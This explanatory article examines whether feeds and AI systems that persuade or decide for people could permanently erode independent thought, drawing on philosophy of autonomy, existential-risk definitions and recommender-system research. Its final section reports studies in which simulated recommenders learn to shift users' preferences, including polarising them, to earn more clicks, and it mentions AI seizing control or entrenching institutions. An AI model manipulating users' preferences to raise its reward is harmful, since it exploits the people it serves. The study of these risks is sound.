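# Erosion of human agency and independent thought as a catastrophic risk from AI and attention technology

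## What it means to lose the capacity for independent thought

The erosion of human agency and independent thought is a proposed catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence and from media that earn money by holding people's attention. Some writers think that social media feeds, and AI systems that persuade people or reason on their behalf, could weaken people's ability to work out for themselves what is true and what is worth wanting. Some go further and argue that permanently losing this ability would be an existential catastrophe (an event or process that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential) even if nobody died of it. That argument requires separate evidence that feeds or chatbots harm people's judgement, that the harm is large and widespread, and that people could not recover from it.

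### Autonomy, agency and independent thought

Agency is the ability to form aims and act effectively on them. Independent thought is the ability and willingness to form, check and revise one's own beliefs and values. Autonomy is governing one's life by beliefs and values one would endorse on reflection, free of other people's control. A person can have one of these without another, though the words overlap in ordinary speech.

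A person can have agency, autonomy or independent thought while lacking one of the others. A woman who gives up meat, plans her meals, does the shopping and sticks to the diet has agency. If her partner has spent a year frightening her with invented stories about food, and she would drop the diet if she saw what he was doing, she is just as effective, but the diet is not autonomous. She might instead be following a religious rule, having thought hard about her faith at twenty and decided to live by it. If she has not thought about the ethics of eating animals since, her diet is autonomous but involves hardly any independent thought. A prisoner who has read everything on the subject and would change her mind for a good argument, but must eat whatever the kitchen serves, has plenty of independent thought but very little agency over what she eats.

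Philosophical accounts of autonomy often start from Harry Frankfurt, who in a 1971 essay sorted desires by what they are about. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A second-order desire is about another desire, such as a smoker's desire not to want a cigarette. A second-order volition is a desire that a particular desire move one to act. As a Pomona College page on the essay explains, Frankfurt's unwilling addict lacks free will because the desire that moves him to act is not the one he wants to move him. His "wanton" lacks it because he has no second-order volitions, and so no preference about which desire moves him. Frankfurt added that a person can feel the lack of this freedom even when his will matches his wishes, if he knows that the match is "not his own doing but only a happy chance".

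Someone who means to spend two minutes on an app, spends fifty and is annoyed with himself is a mild case of the unwilling addict. He can still judge what he should do, but he failed to act on that judgement. The wanton is more alarming here because he no longer has a view about which desires he should act on.

Frankfurt was writing about freedom of the will, and later writers adopted his account as a model of autonomy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* point out. The model has an obvious gap, because a person would pass its test even if a system had shaped both her desires and her opinion of them. John Christman's definition, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), closes this gap by requiring that a person's motives be her own and not the product of "manipulative or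 distorting external forces". But everyone's values come from somewhere (parents, schools, novels), so most of the difficulty lies in deciding which influences distort.

Philosophers also disagree about whether autonomy depends on what a person's values are. *Autonomy, ethical* (Reath 1998) describes one approach on which any values are compatible with autonomy if the person accepts them on her own, and another on which values that are clearly bad for her count as evidence that she lacks it. The definition used here follows the first approach. Its drawback is that a man who has thought about it and is content to watch four hours of short videos a night counts as autonomous, so a critic who thinks he is wasting his life must object on other grounds. This drawback seems acceptable, because otherwise "loss of autonomy" becomes a name for tastes the critic dislikes.

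### How platforms earn money and rank content

In the attention economy, firms earn money by capturing people's attention and selling influence over it. *Attention is all they need* (González de la Torre, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran, 2024) traces the term to Herbert Simon, who observed in 1971 that abundant information makes attention scarce. It traces the business model to nineteenth-century newspapers, which publishers sold cheaply to readers while selling advertisers the chance to be seen. Large platforms use the same model, which *Attention Capitalism* (Newman, 2026) treats as a trade of services for attention. The more attention a platform captures, the more advertising it can sell, so the firm has a reason to design an interface that holds people for as long as possible and brings them back. The industry loosely calls all of this "engagement", which covers time spent as well as emotional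 and mental investment.

The tool that does most of the work is the recommender system, software that selects and orders what each user sees, usually trained to predict or raise engagement. Designs differ between firms, but a typical one runs roughly as follows. When somebody opens the app, the software gathers a pool of candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some that similar users liked. A trained model then estimates, from the user's past behaviour and the features of each post, how likely this user is to like it, comment on it, share it or watch it to the end. The software multiplies each probability by a weight that the firm has chosen, and adds up the results:

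score(user, post) = w₁ · P(like) + w₂ · P(comment) + w₃ · P(share) + …

The recommender system sorts the posts by score, removes those that break the platform's rules, adds advertisements and shows the list. It then records what the user does, and the next round of training uses that record.

Suppose a feed gives a like a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 10. If a friend's holiday photo has a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment, it scores 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. If an angry post about a local road scheme has a 5% chance of a like and a 6% chance of a comment, it scores 0.05 + 0.6 = 0.65 and ranks above the photo. No engineer chose to promote anger, but the angry post ranks higher because comments carry more weight and people reply to things that annoy them.

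Firms adjust the rest of the product similarly. In an A/B test, they give two versions of a feature to large groups of users and compare the results. González de la Torre and colleagues describe a cycle in which people take part, the platform extracts data, and the firm tunes the design.

The formula has no term for whether the user would be glad, on reflection, to have seen the post. In Frankfurt's vocabulary, clicks are good evidence of first-order desires but poor evidence of second-order ones. A firm can narrow this gap by adding a better signal, such as users' answers to a survey. *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation* (Schuster and Lazar, 2024) argues that recommenders could in principle strengthen people's moral agency by cutting through a glut of information to the things that matter. It objects to the systems as firms now design and deploy them.

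### What a chatbot changes

A feed selects things that other people have made and leaves the reader to decide what to think of them, while a chatbot writes an answer to the user's own question. Where a search engine returns ten links that disagree with one another, the chatbot usually weighs the competing views itself and gives one reply, fitted to what the user has told it. It also gives advice and, when a developer connects it to other software, can send emails, book appointments and move money.

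For the woman thinking about meat, a feed affects which farming videos she comes across. A chatbot can tell her whether the arguments in those videos are any good and what to eat instead. An AI agent can order the groceries, so she need not form a detailed intention about dinner. Each technology takes over a later part of the thinking she would otherwise have done herself.

The incentives behind chatbots and feeds also differ, though perhaps less than they first appear to. A company that sells subscriptions gets paid however long customers spend with its chatbot, but it still needs them to renew. A company that puts advertising in its chatbot has the same reason as a feed's operator to keep people using it.

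### Routes to harm

The harms that critics describe happen in different ways. With attention capture, a person's time and focus go to things she would not have chosen on reflection. This can happen without anyone deceiving her or changing her beliefs, and even when the advertisements do not work. There is some reason to think that much targeted advertising has very little effect, and that many recorded clicks are accidental or fraudulent, but a viewer who buys nothing has still lost the time she spent on the platform.

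Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgement or exploits weaknesses in it, often without their knowledge. Ordinary persuasion, by contrast, gives people reasons they can inspect. *Attending to the Online Other* associates the term with cases in which users fail to notice that the platform has already made certain choices for them. That test alone is too broad, since every editor makes choices the reader doesn't see. A well-known Facebook experiment shows how hard it is to classify some cases. For one week, the company and researchers at Cornell University reduced the number of positive or negative posts in the feeds of around 700,000 users. Users who saw fewer negative posts used slightly fewer negative words, and those who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words. The experiment caused a large outcry, although the effects were very small. Reasonable people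 will disagree about whether it was manipulation, because that depends on whether shifting somebody's mood by rearranging her friends' news exploits a weakness in her judgement or merely changes her surroundings.

The last route is handing over judgement, which can happen without deception or distraction. Cognitive offloading means using an external tool to reduce the mental work of a task, as people do with a shopping list. It can lead to deskilling, which is losing a skill, or never acquiring it, because a tool does the work. This harm is hard to explain in terms of autonomy alone. Nobody controls a person who asks a machine because it is quick and usually right, and on reflection she might endorse every decision to do so, but after ten years she may be unable to tell when it is wrong.

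Someone who has stopped doing a task without AI may still be able to do it. Suppose a person has not written a letter without AI help for a year. If she can sit down tomorrow and write a decent one, her capacity is unused. If the first few are poor and the tenth is fine, she was rusty. She has lost the capacity only if time, motive and practice do not bring it back. A child who never learned to write has no earlier capacity to recover. A study that finds people thinking less while a tool is available measures use. Researchers have to take the tool away to measure capacity, and then wait to find out whether any loss is permanent.

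The definition of independent thought includes willingness as well as ability. A society of people who could all check what they hear, but never again felt like doing so, would have kept the capacity but lost most of its value. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin came to hold that autonomy involves the capacity to ask whether one identifies with one's desires, and people can go a long time without asking.

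Both kinds of decline are separate from losing influence over society. In gradual disempowerment, humanity loses influence over its economy, culture and states step by step as AI replaces human participation. This could happen even if people thought as clearly as ever. Voters could also keep all their formal powers but have very few views of their own to express through them.

### James Williams and the humane-technology movement

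*Stand Out of Our Light* (Williams, 2018) is the fullest early statement of the worry. James Williams had worked at Google for over ten years, won the company's highest honour for his work on advertising products, and co-founded the Time Well Spent campaign (CRASSH, *Are digital technologies making politics impossible?*). That campaign started what people now call the humane-technology movement. The movement's best-known organisation, the Center for Humane Technology, has published a "ledger of harms" from digital products and urges people to take back control of their devices.

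Williams distinguishes three "lights" of attention. The spotlight is attention to the task at hand, and losing it is everyday distraction. The starlight is attention to the longer-term goals and values that guide a person. The daylight is the basic capacities, such as reflection and self-regulation, that people use to work out what their goals are. Damage to the daylight makes it harder to "want what we want to want", a phrase Williams takes from Frankfurt.

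Williams's account of the starlight starts with his own habits and moves on to other people's pursuit of fame online, the 2016 American election and the loss of a shared identity in politics. He found that he was spending more and more time writing clever posts that he did not think were worth saying, because he had come to value the likes for their own sake. He calls this pettiness, by which he means pursuing a low-level goal as though it were a higher one. The inventor of the like button had meant it to send people "little bits of positivity", but Williams says it soon came to serve data collection and advertisers. He also observes that people can still detect and correct the error at this level but might not at the level of daylight, so he treats harm to the daylight as the deepest.

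The book's evidence is uneven, and Williams says in the preface that it will be "more exploration than argument". The passages about his own habits persuasively describe how values can drift, but his claims about whole countries rest on thinner material. He notes that the share of people who call it essential to live in a democracy has fallen across many democracies, and that a common form of media is one of the few things those countries share, but they had much else in common in those years. He believes the systems can still be reformed but that the chance is "closing quickly", a claim about irreversibility that he asserts more than he defends. He has also told Princeton Alumni Weekly that attention is a "first-order issue", because people have to attend to the right things before they can deal with climate change or anything else.

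### Where the wrong lies

Even if Williams is right about the effects, philosophers still disagree about what the firms are doing wrong, and the answer affects what would count as a remedy.

One common view is that people are entitled to direct their own attention, and that firms wrong them by steering it. The proposed remedy is more personal control, such as fewer notifications, usage timers, and a feed in date order. Critics call this the libertarian critique. They object that it treats attention as a private resource and preferences as already settled, when people form their preferences partly by attending to things, often together. Some of these critics draw on Buddhist ethics, which treats attention as a practice that people cultivate with some view of which states of mind are worth having, and craving as a part of human nature that redesigning apps would not remove. They seem right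 that control is not enough, because someone with perfect control over their screen may still not know what deserves their attention. But critics who say which ways of attending are good have to defend a view of the good life that many users do not share, a task that the appeal to autonomy avoids.

Other writers object to the market for attention itself. In *Is the Attention Economy Noxious?*, Castro and Pham (2020) consider whether this market tends to produce extremely harmful outcomes for individuals or society, and whether it reflects or stems from weakened agency, regardless of its outcomes. They conclude that it raises concerns on both counts and that governments should regulate it like other harmful, addictive products. Sebastian Watzl, a philosopher at the University of Oslo, makes a similar point when he says that recommending mindfulness to distracted people is like telling victims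 of bicycle theft to buy better locks.

Campbell (2025) goes further in *The Commodification of Attention*, arguing that the trade in attention violates rights and wrongly turns attention into a commodity. He defends coercive paternalism as the right response, rather than nudges or leaving society to develop its own defences. Coercion is an odd response to a worry about lost autonomy, because autonomy is the usual reason for not interfering with people for their own good, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* notes. A paternalist can reply that choices made in this market were never autonomous, which is roughly what the agency test is meant to determine. That reply needs empirical evidence of how much users' agency is weakened.

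Advertising-funded newspapers sold attention for well over a century, and few people wish they had never existed. This also makes it harder to defend the view that selling attention is wrong in itself. If platforms are different because they do it with much more data and precision, then the objection depends on the size of the effects.

In practice, the two views disagree about consent. A well-informed user who has set up her feed as she likes has no complaint if the wrong is interference with individuals, but she may still have one if the wrong is in the market, as a citizen who has to live among other people whose attention has been captured. Neither view fits the case of people handing over their judgement very well, because someone who pays for a chatbot subscription and relies on it for everything has sold no attention and has consented throughout. The market view does offer a reason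 to doubt that the present arrangement is fixed. Newman argues that law shapes attention markets and that their current form was not inevitable. If so, legislatures could change the terms on which platforms trade, though a new statute would not by itself restore skills that people had stopped practising.

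## The argument that this loss would be an existential catastrophe

Anyone who puts the loss of independent thought in the same category as extinction has to explain why people would never recover it, and why a future without it would be worth so little. A country could spend thirty years distracted and badly informed, and lose a great deal, but still recover and do well.

### Bostrom's and Ord's definitions

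The field's standard definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) calls a risk existential if it could bring intelligent life from Earth to an early end, or drastically and permanently destroy its "potential for desirable future development". Such a risk affects all or almost all future generations, and its severity is "crushing", meaning death or a permanent and drastic fall in the quality of life.

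Bostrom sorts existential catastrophes into four classes. The first is human extinction. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, which is roughly the highest attainable level of productivity and control over nature. In flawed realization, humanity reaches maturity but achieves only a small part of the value it could have had, and nobody can feasibly fix this. In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects but later ruins them.

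If people stopped thinking for themselves and invention stopped too, the result would be stagnation. If AI systems kept inventing, the result would be closer to flawed realization, with a rich civilisation whose members had no views of their own about what its wealth was for. Bostrom notes that stagnation is a descriptive category, while calling a future flawed requires a value judgement. Flawed realization seems the likelier fit because AI systems already do some research, so the argument can't avoid a dispute about values.

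Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, describes an existential catastrophe as getting "locked into a bad set of futures". That could mean a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation is intact but has little or no value. The EA Forum's *Dystopia*, a wiki entry on a discussion site for effective altruists, explains how Ord divides dystopias by how many of the people in them want them:

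- Nobody wants an undesired dystopia. The entry borrows an example from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and must join in killing anyone who breaks the rules. Every citizen hates the system, but none of them can safely be the first to stop.
- Some people want an enforced dystopia and impose it on the rest, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.
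- Most people want a desired dystopia. The entry's example, from Bostrom, is a world that has handed everything over to digital minds that turn out not to be conscious, so that the economy thrives and nobody is there to enjoy it.

A population that no longer thinks for itself could belong to any of these groups, depending on how it got there. Workers might rely on AI because their colleagues do, and parents might buy phones because other children have them, even though all of them would vote for everyone to stop. A government or company might prefer an incurious public. Or people might be comfortable, ask a machine what to do and say they like it. This last case is the hardest to assess because nobody is complaining. It also poses a problem for Ord's scheme, which sorts dystopias by what their inhabitants want. People who, like Frankfurt's wanton, had no preference about which of their desires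 they act on might say they were happy, but their answer would be weak evidence that the world was good.

Bostrom's earlier paper, *Existential Risks*, has a similar difficulty. It counts people as victims of a terminal harm if they are dead or so crippled that they have far less "potential to live the sort of life they aspire to". Someone whose aspirations had shrunk to fit her circumstances would not qualify, though a prisoner serving a life sentence plainly would. The word "desirable" in the 2013 definition fixes this, but it requires someone to say what is desirable.

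### Four premises

In its barest form, the argument runs:

1. Feeds and AI systems lower people's capacity for independent thought.
2. The decline reaches nearly everybody.
3. The decline is permanent.
4. A humanity that has permanently lost independent thought forfeits most of the value its future could have had.

If all four premises are true, the loss meets Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe. Someone who doubts each premise can still think the risk deserves attention. To use invented numbers, suppose she gives the first premise an 80% chance and then, assuming each time that the earlier premises hold, gives 30% to near-universality, 10% to permanence and 50% to the loss of most future value. The product is 1.2%, and a 1% chance of losing most of the future would be a very large risk. A reader who instead puts permanence at one in ten thousand will get a figure a thousand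 times smaller.

The claim that the technology lowers the capacity is mainly empirical. Official statements of it are cautious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists risks to human autonomy among the systemic risks of AI, but its summary says only that AI use "may affect people's ability to make informed choices and act on them". Definitions also tend to combine different things. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 272 experts on a list of risks, has a category for loss of agency and autonomy that includes both delegating key decisions to AI and becoming "cognitively enfeebled". A society could delegate a good deal without becoming enfeebled, much as a minister delegates to civil servants.

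There is a theoretical reason to expect AI to do more damage than earlier tools. A calculator carries out a procedure and leaves its user to decide what to calculate and whether the answer makes sense. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) argues that AI automates the integrative reasoning that expertise depends on, so relying on it could also erode critical evaluation and independent judgement. But the paper attributes this loss to "unstructured delegation", in which people hand over evaluation without adopting new practices that keep them involved. If that is right, the decline depends on habits and product design, and the same technology could leave people's judgement intact or even improve it.

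It matters whether the loss is nearly universal, because a minority that still thought for itself could teach everyone else. Competition among persuaders is a good reason to doubt that everyone will end up believing the same falsehoods. Parties, firms, churches and governments want to move people in different directions, so no single one should be able to dominate public opinion. Competition is a weaker reason to doubt that attention capture will become nearly universal, since two apps competing for a teenager's evening may together take up all of it. It is hardly any reason to doubt that cognitive offloading will, because companies that sell rival chatbots compete to do more of the customer's thinking, and a customer who switches between them is still not doing her own.

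### Krook's benevolent AI

Joshua Krook, of the University of Antwerp, gives the most direct defence of the claim that this loss would be existential in *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025). His argument rests on four assumptions. The first is that people have free will and autonomy, and that losing autonomy is an existential threat for which no reward could compensate. The second is that AI is improving exponentially and will become smarter than people at a wide range of tasks. The third is that people will therefore hand over more and more decisions, until deciding for themselves only gets them worse results. The fourth is that institutions will then come to favour AI decisions and resist human ones.

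This loss could happen even if the AI were neither hostile nor badly designed. Krook imagines an artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most of what people can do, that acts in humanity's best interests. He compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a judge decides that a person cannot look after their own interests and gives a guardian control of their affairs. His example is the singer Britney Spears, whose father controlled her money, work and daily schedule under a conservatorship from 2008 to 2021, although she kept performing complicated shows for much of that time. In Krook's future, all of humanity would be in her position. People could still insist on choosing for themselves, but they would do worse than if they submitted to the AI.

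Some people would welcome this, and Krook considers their argument using the example of self-driving cars. He cites an insurance study in which Waymo's driverless cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. If machines drive that much better, perhaps people should stop driving. Krook responds with a story about a car whose software must keep its passenger safe, and so won't take her to her best friend's birthday party on a wet Sunday night.

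The story shows that people can lose freedom by being kept safe, but not that deferring is unreasonable. People already defer to pilots, surgeons and tax advisers, and someone who decides on reflection to let a car drive is exercising her autonomy. Such deference is reasonable when she can tell whether the adviser is any good and can withdraw if not. Both conditions can fail gradually. A person who defers on everything has fewer and fewer chances to learn what good advice looks like, and once cars have no steering wheels she cannot change her mind. Her choice may also bind her grandchildren, who had no say in it. The right to defer therefore meets the objection to each act of delegation, but does not address the worry about their combined effect.

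Krook's argument has two larger problems. He assumes from the start that losing autonomy is an existential threat, so the rest of his case explains how the loss might happen and doesn't support the claim that it would destroy most future value. He defends that assumption with the example of the "happy slave". Slave owners in the American South claimed that slaves were content, and Krook says that modern readers see at once that this could not justify slavery. But he also quotes Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and wrote that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy. If Douglass was right, the owners were wrong about how the slaves felt, and the example doesn't help us decide what to say about people who really are content.

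The AI's benevolence is also hard to reconcile with the value Krook puts on autonomy. If no reward can make up for losing autonomy, an AI that served people's interests would return many decisions to them. His scenario works better with an AI that gives people whatever they ask for, because people often ask for convenience. That possibility is still important, and it is closer to what AI companies sell.

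### Sudden and gradual routes

Krook's future comes about without a disaster. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative existential risks helps to classify it. A decisive risk comes from an abrupt, overwhelming event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller disruptions caused by AI, which weaken a society's resilience until a further shock causes irreversible collapse.

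A decline in independent thought could contribute to a collapse of that kind, as one of the weaknesses that build up. It could also be an end state in its own right, with no shock at all, which is closer to what Krook describes and to the gradual disempowerment thesis that he builds on. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, keep the two possibilities apart with a simple identity:

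P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe)

Here Q is the probability that humanity avoids every permanent end state, given a civilisation-scale catastrophe. The second term covers slow losses. Independent thought plausibly matters to both, because people who could no longer reason well might drift into a permanent loss of influence and would also be worse at rebuilding after a pandemic or a war, which would lower Q. If so, even a decline that lasts only fifty years could raise existential risk, because a catastrophe might happen in that time.

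Sienicki and Sienicki also separate low agency now from a low chance of ever restoring it. They use H for how much agency people have at a given time, on a scale from 0 to 1, and Q for the probability that people avoid losing it permanently. By "agency" they mean humanity's practical influence over the direction of civilisation, not a person's ability to think, but the same distinction can be applied to independent thought. A society whose people do very little of their own thinking might have an H of 0.2 but a Q of 0.95, because it still has demanding schools, competing sources of advice and the legal power to switch systems off. Another society might have an H of 0.7 but a Q that has fallen to 0.3, because it is closing the courses and retiring the staff it would need to manage without AI. On this measure the second society is in far more danger, even though its citizens currently do more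 of their own thinking.

Nearly all empirical research on phones and chatbots bears on something like H. Even if H stayed low for decades, that would not settle whether the loss is permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failing to recover by a given date does not prove that recovery is impossible.

They also hold that a low Q is only a high risk, and that the catastrophe does not happen until the loss is permanent. Not all philosophers define the term that way. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys several definitions, including loss of potential and loss of expected value. If an existential catastrophe is a loss of expected value, it happens when the chance of recovery collapses, even if people later recover by luck. If it is a loss of potential, it is hard to say that it has happened while children can still learn to think.

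### Why the loss might be permanent

Bostrom says a plausible story of permanent civilisational collapse needs "an account of why recovery would not occur". A plausible story of permanent loss of human agency and independent thought needs one too, and writers have proposed several mechanisms that could prevent recovery.

One argument is that people lose the faculty they would need to notice the loss, which is why damage to Williams's "daylight" is so worrying. In 1983 Bainbridge described a small version of this problem in engineering, which she called an irony of automation: the more a system does by itself, the more its operator's skill and awareness decay, leaving the operator least ready to step in when it matters most. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies this to AI agents and adds that users may never acquire the basic skills they would need to catch mistakes. *Unaccountable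 Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) analyses scenarios of AI agents in the workplace and classes 1,420 of them (17%) as erosion of decision-making and oversight, in which workers stop questioning or checking what the agent produces. It calls this harm gradual, cumulative and "easy to miss until it is too late to reverse". The 17% is a share of scenarios and doesn't measure how often this happens in real offices, and the quoted phrase offers no support for its claim that the harm becomes permanent.

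People sometimes notice when they have lost a faculty. A driver who has relied on satellite navigation for years finds out how bad her sense of direction is the first time her phone dies. Poor judgement is harder to detect from the inside, because a person who is bad at weighing arguments usually feels that she is weighing them well. Other people can still detect it, since examiners can set the same test every ten years and older people can remember what their colleagues used to be able to do. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) is more hopeful, suggesting that people who reflect on how their own capacities are degrading may gain humanistic skills such as judgement as they lose technical ones. This would help early in a decline, but by a later stage people might also have lost the capacity for self-reflection.

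People can also lose skills because nobody teaches them any more. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that if AI takes over all the routine work from which junior staff learn, organisations will have no way to train senior staff, and people will be able to delegate work but not judge the result. It suggests designing delegation systems to develop people's skills as well as to be efficient, and requiring experts to write out the reasons for their judgements. Employers can adopt these remedies at any time, as long as somebody can still teach the skills.

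The best argument that the loss would not be permanent is that every child is born with the capacity for agency and independent thought. Feeds and chatbots do not alter human genes, so the loss would have to happen again in each generation. Children have to learn to reason well, and adults who cannot do it make poor teachers. But books and recordings last a long time, a few good teachers can train many others, and adolescents have often rejected what their parents accepted.

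Suppose that each generation has a 5% chance of recovering independent thought, whatever happened before it. The chance that people still lack it after n generations is 0.95ⁿ, or about 36% after 20 generations (roughly 500 years) and 0.6% after 100. Over the timescales that Bostrom has in mind, even a small and steady chance of recovery makes recovery almost certain. He makes a similar point about plateaus in technology, which are more likely to end the longer the period considered. Now suppose that the chance starts at 5% and halves with every generation. The chance that people ever recover is then only about 10%. Anyone who argues that the loss would be permanent therefore has to show that the chance of recovery falls towards zero and stays there, not just that it is small.

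Two further mechanisms might lower it. Krook expects institutions to reject human judgement. For example, a hospital's insurer might refuse to cover a doctor who overrides the diagnostic software, because on average the software is right. *AI as Part of Self* describes a "Sovereignty Trap", in which reclaiming independent judgement becomes too difficult to attempt. But a country could manage what one doctor could not, by paying for practice time and accepting some worse decisions while people relearned. Krook partly concedes this. His abstract calls the decline of autonomy "irrevocable", yet near the end he says only that people may take a long time to re-skill, just as Spears took thirteen years to leave her conservatorship. She was able to leave partly because she could still speak for herself in front of a judge who had the power to end it.

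The other mechanism is that people who profit from the loss of agency defend it. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* imagined everyone delegating to the same tools from two companies, which would weaken critical thinking and increase the owners' influence. Those owners would have a motive to block reform and could expect less resistance every year. But companies fail, owners die and their heirs quarrel, and a competitor may succeed by offering independence to people who miss it.

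These last two mechanisms are much more troubling if AI systems run the institutions and defend the arrangement themselves. Regimes have so far depended on people, who age and change their minds, while software could pursue the same policy for as long as somebody or something maintains it. Feeds alone do not seem able to do this, so the theoretical case for permanence rests almost wholly on future AI systems with authority over institutions. In that scenario, the loss of independent thought is hard to distinguish from a loss of control over AI.

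### How much of the future's value depends on independent thought

Even if the loss were permanent, people might still be healthy, rich, affectionate and amused, and autonomy is one value among several. Someone who thinks that happiness is what matters could consider such a world rather good. Krook's reply that nothing could compensate for lost autonomy is too strong, because people regularly trade small amounts of autonomy for other things, such as when they join an army, enter a monastery or take out a mortgage.

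Bostrom offers a better argument, which does not depend on autonomy being valuable in itself. He imagines a fully reliable genie who offers humanity any future it wishes for. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they might choose a future that looked ideal at the time but was dismally flawed. Since people may be badly confused about what is valuable, he sees great option value in keeping the ability "to recognise value and to steer the future accordingly". He adds that values should not become corrupted along the way. If humanity stopped examining its values, it would be stuck with the ones it held at that point.

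The size of the loss depends on how much worse a merely pleasant future is than the best ones. Suppose that the best futures are worth 100 and a pleasant one missing something important is worth 10. If people who keep examining their values have a 50% chance of reaching one of the best futures, the expected value of their future is 55. If people who have stopped have only a 10% chance, because their values might already be right, the expected value of theirs is 19, about two thirds less. But if the pleasant future is worth 80, the two figures are 90 and 82, and the loss is less than a tenth, which would be regrettable but not an existential catastrophe.

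Which set of numbers is closer depends on the moral theory. According to the EA Forum's entry, a classical utilitarian might regard even a world in which everyone lives like today's most privileged people as a dystopia if it became permanent, because a world designed to maximise good experiences could contain far more of them. Someone mainly concerned with preventing suffering, on the other hand, may not consider Bostrom's world of unconscious machines a catastrophe. They might say the same of a contented and unthinking population.

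AI complicates the argument from option value as well. If machines could recognise value and guide events wisely, a good future would no longer depend on human thought. Bostrom defines "humanity" as Earth-originating intelligent life, so a future in which machines think well and people do not might not count as a catastrophe on his definition. It would count as one on Sienicki and Sienicki's definition, which concerns the influence of human beings. In practice, people would need their own judgement to assess whether the machines were wise before trusting them. This is a strong reason to keep that judgement while they decide what to hand over, but a weaker reason to think they must keep it for ever.

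A last objection is that talk of "desired dystopias" invites paternalism. If contented people can be living in a catastrophe, a government could dismiss anybody's preferences as false and overrule them for their own good, much as Campbell recommends for the attention market. The danger is real, and any version of the argument that depends on knowing people's preferences are false cannot escape it. The argument from option value depends instead on the premise that nobody, including the government, knows enough about what is worth wanting to close the question. That counts against officials who would impose their own answer as well as companies whose products discourage people from asking. It supports measures that keep alternatives open, such as teaching children to work without AI and making sure that people can leave a service easily. Teaching children this way still imposes exercises on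 some who would rather not do them, though schools have always required work of that kind.

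## Models of how optimisation and convenience could weaken judgement

Researchers have built mathematical models of two ways in which feeds and AI systems might weaken people's judgement. In one, software trained to raise engagement gets more of it by changing what its users want. In the other, good advice becomes so easy to get that people stop learning, and the knowledge they share shrinks. Such models are useful when sceptics doubt that an outcome could happen at all, because they can show that it follows from stated assumptions. Most of the disagreement is about whether those assumptions hold for real people, which the models cannot establish.

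### Systems that gain by changing what users want

Suppose a feed can show a user either of two kinds of content. Content A produces 0.5 units of engagement at every step and leaves her tastes unchanged. Content B produces only 0.1 at the first step, but seeing it shifts her tastes, so it produces 0.6 at every later step. Over T steps, A produces 0.5T and B produces 0.1 + 0.6(T − 1). A produces more over three steps (1.5 to 1.3), the two are equal over five (2.5 each), and B produces more over ten (5.5 to 5.0).

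The better choice therefore depends on how far into the future the training counts clicks. Software trained only to get the next click will pick A. Reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error to maximise its reward over a sequence of actions, can learn to pick B. If the sequence has no fixed end and each step counts for a fraction γ of the one before, B is the better choice when γ is above 0.8. The system can learn this without any instruction that users have tastes or that it should alter them, as long as it tries B often enough for the later clicks to show up in its data.

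None of this shows whether the user is worse off. Content B could be gambling tips or a piano course that is tedious at first and rewarding later, and counting clicks would not reveal which.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call this effect auto-induced distributional shift, meaning a change in the data an algorithm receives that is caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. A recommender can cause it by changing users' interests, or by driving away the users whose clicks are hardest to predict. Krueger and colleagues found that even an algorithm trained only on immediate results can have an incentive to cause this shift if a second process selects between versions of the software. In one test, a program played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, so that defecting gained it half a point immediately but lost it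 a full point in the next round. Programs trained only on the current round learned to defect, as intended. When the researchers trained many programs side by side and kept replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best, the programs often learned to cooperate, giving up points now to gain more in later rounds.

They then tried this kind of selection on a toy news recommender with simulated users. Selection made the recommender more accurate, but users' interests also drifted faster and further, and after a few hundred steps the audience had usually shrunk to a single type of user. Some drift was built into the simulation, because every article at the top of the page raised a simulated reader's interest in its topic. The experiment therefore shows that selection can increase existing drift, but not that news affects real readers this way. Firms' A/B tests also select between versions of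 their software, so tests that run for weeks could favour versions that slowly change users in ways the ranking model itself never took into account.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) describe a strategy that a recommender might learn. They say a system exploits user tampering if it sometimes makes different recommendations from those it would have learned to make, with the same training, if recommendations didn't affect users' preferences. Their simulated recommender offered each user 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. They assumed that posts from the other side would make a partisan user keener on her own side, based on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can polarise people.

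With left-wing users, the trained system began by showing mostly left-wing and centrist posts, which revealed their leanings. It then switched to right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked but which made them more partisan, and showed them left-wing posts for the second half of the sequence. It did the reverse with right-wing users. A strongly left-wing user started with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking a right-wing one, so showing her a right-wing post instead of a left-wing one reduced expected clicks by 0.3. But the right-wing posts could raise her chance of clicking later left-wing posts to as much as 75%. The system did not use this strategy on centrists, because its posts did not change their tastes.

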